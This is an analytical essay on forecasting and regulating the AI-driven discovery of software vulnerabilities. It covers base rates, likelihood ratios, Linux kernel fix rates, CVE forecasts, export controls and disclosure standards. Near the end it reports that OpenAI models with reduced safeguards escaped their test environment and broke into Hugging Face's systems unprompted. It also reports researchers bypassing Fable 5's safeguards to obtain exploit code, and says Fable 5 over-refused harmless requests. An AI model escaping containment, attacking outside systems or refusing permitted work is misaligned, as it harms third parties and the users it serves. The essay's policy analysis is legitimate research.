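The Next Web argues for defensive searching on the grounds that an attacker never reaches a flaw that its vendor finds and patches. But the patch prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw, and the chance of that used to be small. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits. The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after discovery, and in a typical year other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of them.

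At that rate, if a lab found 1,000 flaws and told only the maintainers, outsiders would find about 14 of them during a 90-day disclosure period. The lab would have time to wait for a careful patch, and fixing most of the flaws would make no difference to anybody for years. But RAND's exploits came from one private group, and estimates for other software are higher. In 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied flaws mainly in browsers and phones, and estimated that other people rediscovered 15 to 20% of them within a year. At 20%, outsiders would find 54 of the 1,000 during the 90 days.

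Both estimates date from a time when finding a flaw required an expert's attention. In Echo's comparison of three AI models, each model found on average about 16% of the flaws another found, apparently in a single scan. At that rate, an attacker who scanned the same projects with a different model might find 160 of the lab's 1,000 flaws in days. Few attackers will scan every project, so this is close to a worst case. Still, this overlap means searching first is worth more than it was in 2017, and a long wait for the patch is more dangerous.

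Once a patch is public, attackers can learn from it where the flaw was. Who benefits depends on how users get the patch. A company that runs a website can fix it for every customer at once, and Google notes that cloud providers often do this without requesting a CVE. A browser that updates itself protects most users within days. BeyondTrust customers who managed their own servers had less than four days before the first attacks.

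Searching first also helps less where flaws are plentiful. Echo's results implied that its three models had together missed more issues than they found, and an attacker may need only one. In such code, repairs protect users for long mainly when they remove a whole family of flaws. Kernel maintainers did this earlier in 2026, when they deleted a batch of old drivers and all the code for ISDN, an obsolete kind of digital telephone line. The deleted code had accounted for dozens of CVEs, and deleting it also removed any undiscovered flaws it contained.

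## Turning an announcement into a forecast

Officials need a forecast as well as a verdict on the announcement, because whether an AI-generated fix comes in time depends on what maintainers, rival labs and attackers do next. The forecaster chooses an outcome that can be checked on a known date and starts from how often similar things have happened. They then adjust that estimate up or down for each piece of evidence about the new case. Finally, they check the result against current trends, because the past cases may come from a time when things moved more slowly.

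### Why one discount is not enough

A forecast needs a question that can be settled, such as whether Linux developers will have fixed half of OpenAI's 948 kernel flaws by the end of March, rather than whether AI hacking will "change everything". Most announcements raise at least four such questions, and each has its own starting point.

| Subject | A question that can be settled | Where to start |
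|---|---|---|
| Capability | Will an outside tester reproduce the result within six months? | Eight of 12 prominent past claims were true as stated |
| Spread | Will a model that anyone can download match it within a year? | Such models have trailed the leaders by about four to seven months |
| Fixes | How many of the reported flaws will maintainers fix in five months? | Maintainers had fixed one in eight of Anthropic's reports by November |
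| Attacks | How many of the flaws will attackers use within a year? | Roughly 1% of new flaws, or fewer |

The right discount for a lab's announcement depends on what is being forecast, so the flat discount that some readers apply, perhaps half, can mislead them. In Anthropic's search of open-source software, outside firms confirmed 94% of the reports they reviewed, so halving would have greatly underestimated how many flaws were real. Maintainers had fixed only about an eighth of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported by November, so halving would have overestimated repairs fourfold. It would have overestimated attacks by far more, because attackers had used only about 1% of the published flaws that AI had found.

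### How far a piece of evidence should move the estimate

Evidence supports a claim only to the extent that it is more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. The arithmetic is easiest with odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance that the claim is true for every four that it is false, or a probability of 20%.

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability if it is false)

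Suppose a lab announces that its model can usually take over a fully updated phone, and its post describes three spectacular successes. The two-in-three base rate comes mostly from narrower claims, so a forecaster might assume that only one in five claims this ambitious is true. If the claim is true, the chance that the lab would publish such a post is perhaps 90%. If it is false, the chance might still be 60%, because a lab whose model succeeded once in a hundred attempts could also find three good examples. The post is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

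Then an outside team chooses its own phones, counts every attempt and gets the same result. That might happen 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, a ratio of 4. The 20% allows for the team making a mistake or choosing easy phones.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The lab's post of highlights | 1.5 | 1.5 to 4 | 27% |
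| Outside confirmation | 4 | 6 to 4 | 60% |

These numbers are illustrative. The outside test moves the odds more because it could easily have failed. If the team had been unable to reproduce the result, the ratio would have been 20 ÷ 80, or a quarter, and the probability would have fallen from 27% to about 9%. A post of highlights is very unlikely to lower the odds, because the lab decides what goes into it.

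The same result can support one claim and undermine another. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a Russian account of the Linux run, reports that only 21 of the 948 root exploits worked in the locked-down system that Google uses for its kernelCTF hacking contest. That is about 2%, so a claim that most of them would defeat a hardened machine would be wrong. But contestants had demonstrated only 26 such exploits in 2026, so 21 from a single run is strong evidence that the model can compete with specialists.

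OpenNET also reports that OpenAI tested the exploits on typical Linux distributions with standard defences enabled, including randomised memory addresses. This largely addresses the concern that the exploits work only on a specially weakened test kernel. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, so results from kernel maintainers who tried a sample of the exploits would change the odds further.

### Counting the same evidence twice

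Multiplying ratios works only if each one measures what the new evidence adds to the evidence already counted. Within two days of OpenAI's post, news sites in several languages had repeated the figure of 948. If a forecaster gave five such articles a ratio of 1.5 each, the odds would rise 7.6-fold and a 20% probability would become 65%, although nobody had tested another exploit. After the post was published, those articles were about as likely to appear whether the post was right or wrong, so each should get a ratio close to 1 unless the journalist checked something independently.

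Shared weaknesses can be harder to spot. Mythos Preview did best on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym, for example, but Anthropic ran its own models in both tests. If each result alone deserved a ratio of 4 and the two were independent, the combined ratio would be 16, and a 20% probability would rise to 80%. If a mistake in Anthropic's set-up could have affected both, the second result might deserve a ratio of only 1.5, and the probability would rise to 60%. The UK AI Security Institute's network tests add more evidence, because the institute ran them itself.

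### How many of the 948 Linux flaws will developers fix by 31 March 2027?

For this question, a flaw counts as fixed when a change that removes it enters the main version of the kernel's source code, regardless of who wrote the change or whether anybody has installed the new version. Deleting an old driver that contains the flaw also counts. The best evidence would be a public list matching each flaw to a code change, and the next best would be a tally from OpenAI. If neither has appeared by the end of June, the question should be void, since guessing the answer afterwards would defeat its purpose.

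Developers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws (6%) by early November, according to Amprazis (2026), in *Η AI εντόπισε 948 ευπάθειες στο Linux μέσα σε μόλις 30 ώρες*. But OpenAI had by then reported only 304 (32%) to maintainers, which may well be the third that Fadilpašić described as under public discussion. If all 61 fixed flaws were among those 304, maintainers had fixed a fifth of the flaws reported to them.

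Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a precedent, and fixes there came slowly. Maintainers had fixed one in eight of the reported vulnerabilities, or 12%, but many of the reports were new. A fairer comparison uses the 1,596 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported by May. Maintainers had fixed at most 39% of these after more than five months, assuming all 629 fixes counted by November were in that group. The true share is probably between 12% and 39%, because older reports have had more time. At those rates, maintainers would fix about 120 to 370 of the 948 flaws in the nearly five months from OpenAI's post to the end of March.

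The early pace of kernel fixes suggests a higher total. Fikar's *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře* dates OpenAI's search to October, so the 61 fixes probably took between two and five weeks, or about 12 to 30 a week. Another 21 weeks at that pace would bring the total to between about 320 and 700.

The kernel's developers have advantages over many of the projects in Anthropic's programme. OpenAI generated a patch for every flaw, and OpenNET reports that a person checked each one. The developers are also used to fixing many vulnerabilities, nearly 2,000 in each kernel release according to TechSpot (2026). With a release every nine or ten weeks, they could fix about 4,000 by the end of March, and the remaining 887 flaws would be 22% of that. OpenAI also says in a heading that maintainers are moving quickly, though it has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

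There are also reasons to expect the pace to drop. Developers may have taken the easiest patches first. Fikar points out that individual maintainers must now review the patches, and some parts of the kernel have very few maintainers. The same people are also receiving reports from other AI tools. Some patches may be wrong even if they pass every automatic check, as Team Atlanta found.

OpenAI also has to send the remaining 644 reports, which makes its own schedule as important as the maintainers' speed.

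| Scenario | Reported by the end of January | Share of those fixed by 31 March | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reports slowly and maintainers keep to the faster Glasswing rate | 500 | 40% | 200 |
| Reports arrive steadily and most patches need only small changes | 750 | 60% | 450 |
| OpenAI reports everything and maintainers accept most patches quickly | 948 | 80% | 760 |

A reasonable forecast is 450 fixes, with an 80% chance that the number falls between 200 and 750. Fixing more than half of the flaws is therefore slightly less likely than not. The range is wide because the early pace is estimated from 61 fixes and an uncertain starting date.

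A steady pace towards 450 would bring the total to about 210 by the end of December, so a count far from that would be a good reason to change the forecast. If OpenAI has reported almost all the flaws by the end of January, the middle estimate should rise to about 600. If it has reported fewer than 400, perhaps because maintainers asked it to slow down, the estimate should fall to about 250. Deleting a group of old drivers could add dozens of fixes in a day.

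The kernel could still contain such flaws after 948 fixes, because OpenNET reports that the agents narrowed their search to 2.8 million lines, 7% of the code. Dividing 948 by 0.07 gives about 13,500, but that isn't a sound forecast of the total because the agents chose the code most likely to contain flaws.

### Has Anthropic's forecast of May 2026 come true?

On 22 May 2026, Cheng and colleagues wrote that they believed "Mythos-level models will become widely available in the next 6-12 months". That 6-12 month window began on 22 November 2026 and ends on 22 May 2027. They defined neither "Mythos-level" nor "widely available", so whether the forecast comes true depends on how one reads those terms.

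| Reading | Evidence by early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Another lab has a model that is as good at exploitation | GPT-6 Astra exploited all 41 flaws in ExploitBench in September | True, but earlier than forecast |
| The public can use such a model, though not to write exploits | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and blocked requests for exploits | True, but earlier than forecast |
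| Anybody can use such a model to write exploits | The open-weight Kimi K3 exploited none of the 41 flaws in July | Unsettled until 22 May 2027 |

The last reading fits the original post best, because Cheng and colleagues added that exploit development would need far less expertise as these models spread. That drop will not happen while companies refuse requests for exploits, so Anthropic should get credit for seeing that its lead would be short, but not yet for a correct forecast.

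A forecaster can turn the open reading into a sharper question. Will somebody publish a test by 22 May 2027 in which an open-weight model exploits at least 18 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws to run its own code, as Mythos Preview did in the main test? ExploitBench is a better test for this than the Firefox experiment Anthropic reported, because it has a fixed number of flaws and attempts.

A probability of about 75% seems fair. If open-weight models stayed seven months behind the leaders, they would reach that level with six months to spare. The ability to find flaws has already spread. TechSpot reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects. But exploiting flaws is a separate skill, and Kimi K3 was still far behind at it in July. A developer could also keep its best model's weights private, or nobody might run the test.

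Readers can score a forecaster who gives probabilities. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A 75% forecast scores 0.06 if the event happens and 0.56 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 either way. Anthropic gave no probability, so its statement can't be scored this way, but it does give a date, which makes it much easier to check than a general warning.

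### FIRST's forecast of new vulnerabilities

A forecast with numbers can also fail. A recent example comes from FIRST, an international non-profit association of security response teams. Its original forecast for 2026, published on 11 February, had a median of 59,427 new CVEs and a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026).

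Early reports that the forecast was failing were misleading. In May, Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, calculated that publications from January to April were 46.3% above FIRST's forecast, but he used a yearly total of 43,757, far below FIRST's published median. His figures imply about 20,300 CVEs by the end of April. If CVEs appeared evenly through the year, FIRST's median implied about 19,500 by then, so the real error was only 4%. Gamblin raised his projection for the year to 65,632 and attributed almost all of the excess to two organisations that were scaling up dramatically.

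FIRST revised its forecast to around 66,000 in June, according to Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026). The revised forecast was much further off than the May figures had suggested. Abdullahi reported that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than 50% above the forecast with six weeks left.

VulnCheck's figures imply about 35,000 new CVEs in the first half of the year. The other 65,000 arrived in the next four and a half months, so the monthly rate rose from about 5,800 to 14,400. At that rate, the year will end with about 122,000 CVEs, just outside the 90% interval from February. One miss would not prove that the interval was badly made, since a 90% interval should miss one time in ten.

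FIRST's June forecast had more data than the February one but came just before AI-found flaws reached the catalogue in large numbers. An average of past months could not have shown the increase, but forecasters could have anticipated it by also looking at how many reports maintainers were receiving, which had risen sharply by the spring. Even a perfect forecast of CVEs would be a poor guide to attacks, though. Trend Micro, which sells security products, notes that the share of new vulnerabilities rated critical has roughly halved as their number has grown.

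### How quickly models take on longer hacking tasks

The most common way to chart progress in hacking ability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) estimated this in June 2025 using tasks from five benchmarks. It used human time as a measure of difficulty and fitted a curve showing how each model's success rate fell as tasks became harder. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

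| Estimate | Reliability | Time for the horizon to double | Horizon of the best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | About 5 months | 6 minutes |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | – |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months since late 2024 | – |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 | About 3 hours |

The Lyptus figures come from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Joining them to Peters's would be a mistake, because only estimates from the same series of tests can show a trend. The combined figures would have the horizon rising from six minutes in June 2025 to three hours when Claude Opus 4.6 came out eight months later. That is nearly five doublings, or one every seven weeks, which is faster than either study found. Peters lists the single-shot evaluations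 among the weaknesses of his early work, while Lyptus gave models two million tokens for each task.

Small changes in the doubling time can greatly change a forecast. A three-hour horizon would grow to about 8.5 hours in a year if it doubled every eight months, and to almost 18 hours if it doubled every 4.7 months. Over three months, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7, then found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above even the new trend. It could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of faster growth, and it warns that its curve is not a prediction.

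A forecaster can allow for both an isolated jump and faster growth. If the jump was isolated, progress should continue at the old rate from a higher starting point. If growth has sped up, the gap above the old trend should widen with each new generation of models. GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest network in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never completed it. This result fits faster growth better, but the test does not measure a time horizon.

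Some trends in test scores have to stop because models run out of problems to solve. Cheng and colleagues measured how much simulated money models could steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The total for Anthropic's recent models doubled every 0.7 months and reached $35 million with Mythos Preview. At that rate it would pass $5 trillion within a year, but Mythos Preview had already exploited all 12 contracts, so the total had little room to rise even if later models were much better. Scores on ExploitBench have since reached the same limit.

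### Two opposite mistakes

Some people treat a demonstration as if it were already in use. Amprazis values OpenAI's findings at between $18.9 million and $66.3 million in bug bounties, against $1.2 million spent on the model. The range matches 948 exploits multiplied by the $20,000 to $70,000 that hacking contests pay for one such exploit, according to OpenNET. No contest would buy 948 exploits at that price, and a sudden supply would push the price down. Forecasting attacks from the number of working exploits would be a similar mistake, because each attacker still needs access to the machine, a reason to use that flaw and victims who have not installed the patch.

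The opposite mistake is to dismiss fast growth in capability because adoption was slow in the past. Fuzzing took 23 years to come into regular use, which is a fair guide to how slowly a water company may change its habits but doesn't limit what the next model can do. Attackers also don't need a purchasing department's approval, and by autumn some were already using the free framework Cairn.

When OpenAI or another lab announces a better model, the capability forecast should change at once if the tests are good, and so should the forecast for its spread if rivals are close behind. The forecast for fixes should change only when there is evidence that maintainers are accepting patches. The forecast for attacks should change more slowly than the capability forecast, but faster than it would have in 2016, because an agent that can adapt an exploit to a new target removes some of the work that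 used to hold attackers back.

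## Deciding policy on a claim that is not yet settled

Officials often have to act while a lab's claim is still at most probable. They can do so before settling it, because some measures do less harm than others if the claim is wrong. If a government speeds up patching because of a model that turns out to be ordinary, it has still closed some flaws, whereas if it blocks that model, companies lose a product and defenders lose a tool without anyone being safer.

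### Measures that help even if the claim is half true

| Measure | What it achieves if the lab exaggerated | Dependence on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Faster patching | Closes flaws that attackers already use | Low |
| Money and staff for maintainers | Reduces an existing backlog | Low |
| Better data on exploited flaws | Shows whether attacks are rising, whatever the cause | Low |
| Delaying a release | Gives testers some time | High |
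| Restricting access to a model | Almost nothing | High |
| Emergency powers | Almost nothing, and sets a precedent | High |

If a claim is only half true, for example because the model finds thousands of flaws but can exploit few of them, maintainers still need help with the reports. Faster patching would be useful even without AI, since attackers still use many old flaws. Better data would also help officials decide on the other measures. The US government's list of exploited flaws is missing many that attackers use, so a government with its own decoy machines could learn much sooner whether new flaws were leading to attacks.

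President Trump ordered several measures of this kind on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave agencies 30 days to speed up the defence of federal systems and set up a clearinghouse, which is meant to prevent duplicate scans, confirm the flaws that organisations find and decide which patches are most urgent. It also told officials to look for grant money for developers of AI that detects vulnerabilities. Money for repairs would have done more good, because maintainers were already receiving more reports than they could handle.

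The labs' own spending had a similar bias. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Claude Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to open-source organisations. Partners can also use the credits for repairs, but credits don't pay a maintainer's salary. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme that supplies labour. Engineers from the security company Trail of Bits check every finding before a maintainer sees it, then help write the patch. By 22 June they had worked on 19 projects, identified hundreds of security issues and got dozens of patches accepted.

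### When restriction is worth its cost

Suppose a lab says its new model would let ordinary criminals write exploits that only specialists can write today. The government can allow the release or have the lab limit the model to approved defenders for three months. The table gives invented costs in millions of dollars.

| Decision | Cost if the claim is true | Cost if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
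| Release now | 1,000 | 0 |
| Restrict for three months | 300 | 100 |

If the claim is true, releasing the model leads to $1,000 million of extra damage from attacks. Restriction prevents $800 million of that, since some criminals get access anyway, but it costs $100 million in lost sales and weaker defence. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, the expected costs are:

release = 1,000 × *p*

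restrict = 300 × *p* + 100 × (1 − *p*) = 100 + 200 × *p*

Releasing the model and restricting it have the same expected cost when *p*, the probability that the lab's claim is true, is 12.5%. At 60%, releasing it has an expected cost of $600 million and restricting it $220 million. At 5%, the figures are $50 million and $110 million. Restricting has the lower expected cost whenever *p* is above 12.5%, so an official could reasonably restrict a model while believing that the lab's claim was probably false.

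Faster patching has no such threshold. If it cost $50 million and prevented $300 million of damage when the claim was true and $100 million when it was false, it would be worthwhile however likely the claim was to be true.

The 12.5% threshold is the cost of restriction divided by the damage it would prevent if the claim were true. If restriction prevented only $200 million of damage, the threshold would be 50%. Officials will rarely know either number well, but they can ask whether the damage prevented is likely to be two or eight times the cost.

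### How open-weight models move the threshold

Restriction prevents less damage if attackers can download another model with much of the same ability. Let *s* be the share of the damage that attackers could do with the other model anyway. The threshold becomes:

*p* = 100 ÷ (800 × (1 − *s*))

| Share attackers could do anyway | Damage that restriction prevents ($ million) | Restriction is worthwhile above |
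|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 400 | 25% |
| 75% | 200 | 50% |
| 90% | 80 | Never |

The table slightly understates the case for restriction, because defenders can also download the other model. If $60 million of the $100 million cost came from weaker defence, a model that replaced 75% of the ability would reduce that part to $15 million. The total cost would then be $55 million and the threshold 27.5%. If it replaced 90%, restriction would be worthwhile above 57.5%.

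The share also depends on the ability in question. Public models could find many of the flaws Mythos Preview had found, so limiting access to flaw-finding would have achieved little. But open-weight models were still far behind at writing exploits in July, so the case for restricting that ability was much stronger. That case weakens as open-weight models catch up, so any restriction should expire on a set date unless new evidence supports renewing it.

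### The meeting with the banks

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the two officials wanted the banks to know about the risk and protect their systems. The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting that Friday, and the Bank of England planned one.

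The officials had little independent public evidence. Anthropic had briefed the government privately, but nearly all its findings were still secret. None of its published examples concerned a bank's own systems. The closest was a browser exploit that let one website read data from another, such as the victim's bank.

Giving a warning takes little effort, so the lab's word was a good enough reason to give one. The lack of a record of the meeting is harder to defend. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* points out that the meeting produced no rules, written summary or public statement. If one of the banks later suffers an attack, a court may have to decide whether its directors ignored a warning that nobody wrote down. Under the article's proposal, each bank would receive a confidential summary, which its board would have to consider. Officials could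 also use the summary to check later whether the evidence they relied on had held up.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released two versions of a newer model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 was for selected partners and had fewer safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either version. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both off for everyone.

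The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code that showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could write the same exploit. On the day of the order, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given only verbal evidence. That statement mentioned minor, already known flaws but not the exploit.

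If Anthropic's tests were right, attackers could already do everything the report demonstrated, and restriction was not worthwhile at any probability. Officials may have worried instead that the same method would unlock many more of the underlying model's capabilities. Anthropic itself thought somebody would probably find a general way around such safeguards eventually. A pause of a few days to test the method would have been a reasonable precaution, but the order had no announced end date.

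The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. The filter also refuses harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order's legal basis was doubtful because the department had treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had said in published opinions that remote access to software was not one. A customer with staff in Canada sued. The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that this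 encouraged speculation that officials were targeting Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

### Testing under secret rules

CAISI already had voluntary agreements to test major developers' models before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The June executive order added a classified test of hacking ability. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Just Security reports that Trump withdrew that draft hours before the signing ceremony in May because it might slow American companies competing with China.

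The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. OpenAI's experience supports that description. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still switched off, the company limited access to GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026).

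*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials completed the detailed framework in early August, but they did not publish it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later withheld key documents despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that large developers have seen the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release. It therefore can't stop Chinese open-weight models from reducing the benefit of holding back American ones.

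Keeping the test problems secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train models to pass the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, and that the government publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners.

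Independent testing abroad has also had a setback. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in September without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asks whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Any such barrier is only partial, since the institute has tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the UK government announced planned changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents in October.

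The newest American commitment dates from 4 December. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports a White House statement that AI developers had agreed to set minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027 and to hire an external auditor to verify that their models are safe.

### What each side gains

Labs gain when investors and customers believe that their models are exceptionally powerful. On the day Trump signed the executive order, Anthropic disclosed that it had confidentially filed to sell shares, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). Partners could also pay for Anthropic's restricted model once the free credits ran out.

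In April, Anthropic benefited if Mythos Preview seemed far more capable than other models, but in June, with its products switched off, it benefited if the abilities that Amazon had exposed seemed ordinary. Each claim needs its own evidence, though both can be true because Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block the most dangerous abilities.

Many critics sell competing products. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc, for example, gain if customers conclude that a good scaffold matters more than an expensive model. Amazon, which reported the bypass, sells access to Anthropic's models, so its report could have hurt its own business.

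These interests suggest which omissions a reader should look for, though they don't make any of the claims false. A lab is more likely to leave out failed runs and comparisons with cheap tools, while a company promoting cheap models is more likely to leave out the models' false alarms, as AISLE did in its first test. Admissions against a company's interest deserve more weight. For example, OpenAI wrote in June that frontier models produce "a high volume of false positives", although it was introducing a programme to filter them out.

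Restricted access to a model makes a lab's claims about its hacking ability harder to check. Critics without access can show that public models find the same flaws, but they can't measure how much better the restricted model is. Partners with access can measure this, but they depend on the lab for continued access and may hesitate to publish an unfavourable result.

### The arguments over restricted release

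A lab that restricts access at first can widen it later, but it can't take back exploits that criminals have already written. Anthropic's first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, whose software runs on most of the world's computers and phones, so their repairs can protect people who never use the model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may be temporary.

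A hacking contest in Berlin offers some evidence that it helps when defenders search for flaws before attackers do. OpenAI found a Firefox flaw during safety tests of GPT-5.5, and Mozilla patched it two days before the contest. By OpenAI's account, five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew, and nobody demonstrated a Firefox exploit. Several teams had probably found the same flaw independently. If so, an attacker could have found it too, and the patch removed a real risk.

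Restricting access does the most harm to defenders who are not partners. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports their complaint that limited access puts them at a disadvantage. The executive order partly acknowledges the problem by directing officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain these tools, but foreign organisations have no such help.

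The head start may also be too short to use well. Mythos Preview's clear lead lasted only a few months, and by November maintainers had not fixed most of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Finding more flaws while access to a model is restricted does little good if the patches arrive after the restriction ends.

Restricting who can use a model also does not make it harmless. OpenAI reports that during its own hacking tests, models with reduced safeguards escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. Limits on customer access could not have prevented this, because OpenAI was running the models itself.

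A lab can also release a model widely while blocking its most dangerous uses. Fable 5 worked this way, but it also refused many harmless requests. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals who can show that they qualify. Such a system hinders defenders less than a complete restriction, provided that the lab decides applications quickly and smaller organisations can qualify. There is a good case for temporary limits on writing exploits, but limits on finding flaws are harder to justify when public models can do much of the same work.

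### A disclosure standard

Officials could make better decisions if every announcement of automated hacking came with the same nine disclosures. The table shows how much of this information appeared in three announcements from 2026.

| Disclosure | Anthropic, April: Mythos Preview | OpenAI, June: Patch the Planet | OpenAI, November: Linux run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts, including failures | For some tests | No | One run, with 2,308 candidates |
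| Total cost | For some searches | No | About $1.2 million |
| False reports | No rate | "High volume", no number | Partly: 1,724 candidates reproduced |
| How the lab chose which findings to check | Most severe first | People checked every report sent | Working exploit for each of the 948 |
| Severity as judged by maintainers | No | No | None reported |
| Comparison with existing tools | Earlier models only | Estimates of time saved | Earlier model only |
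| Defences enabled | Partly, with contradictions | No | Standard defences on |
| Outside access | About 50 partner organisations | Security firms and maintainers | Selected customers |
| Date for publishing outcomes | Yes: a report within 90 days | No date | None reported |

Anthropic published its report after 45 days and included the rate of false reports, which had been missing. None of the three announcements compared the model with a well-prepared fuzzer on the same budget. Maintainers' ratings were also missing, though OpenAI gave Mozilla's ratings of the Firefox flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found. Labs can therefore supply such ratings when maintainers have had time to judge.

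If a detail has to stay secret, a government tester could check it during the 30-day review. Or one of the external auditors that American developers have agreed to hire could check it, using a sample of findings that the auditor chooses.
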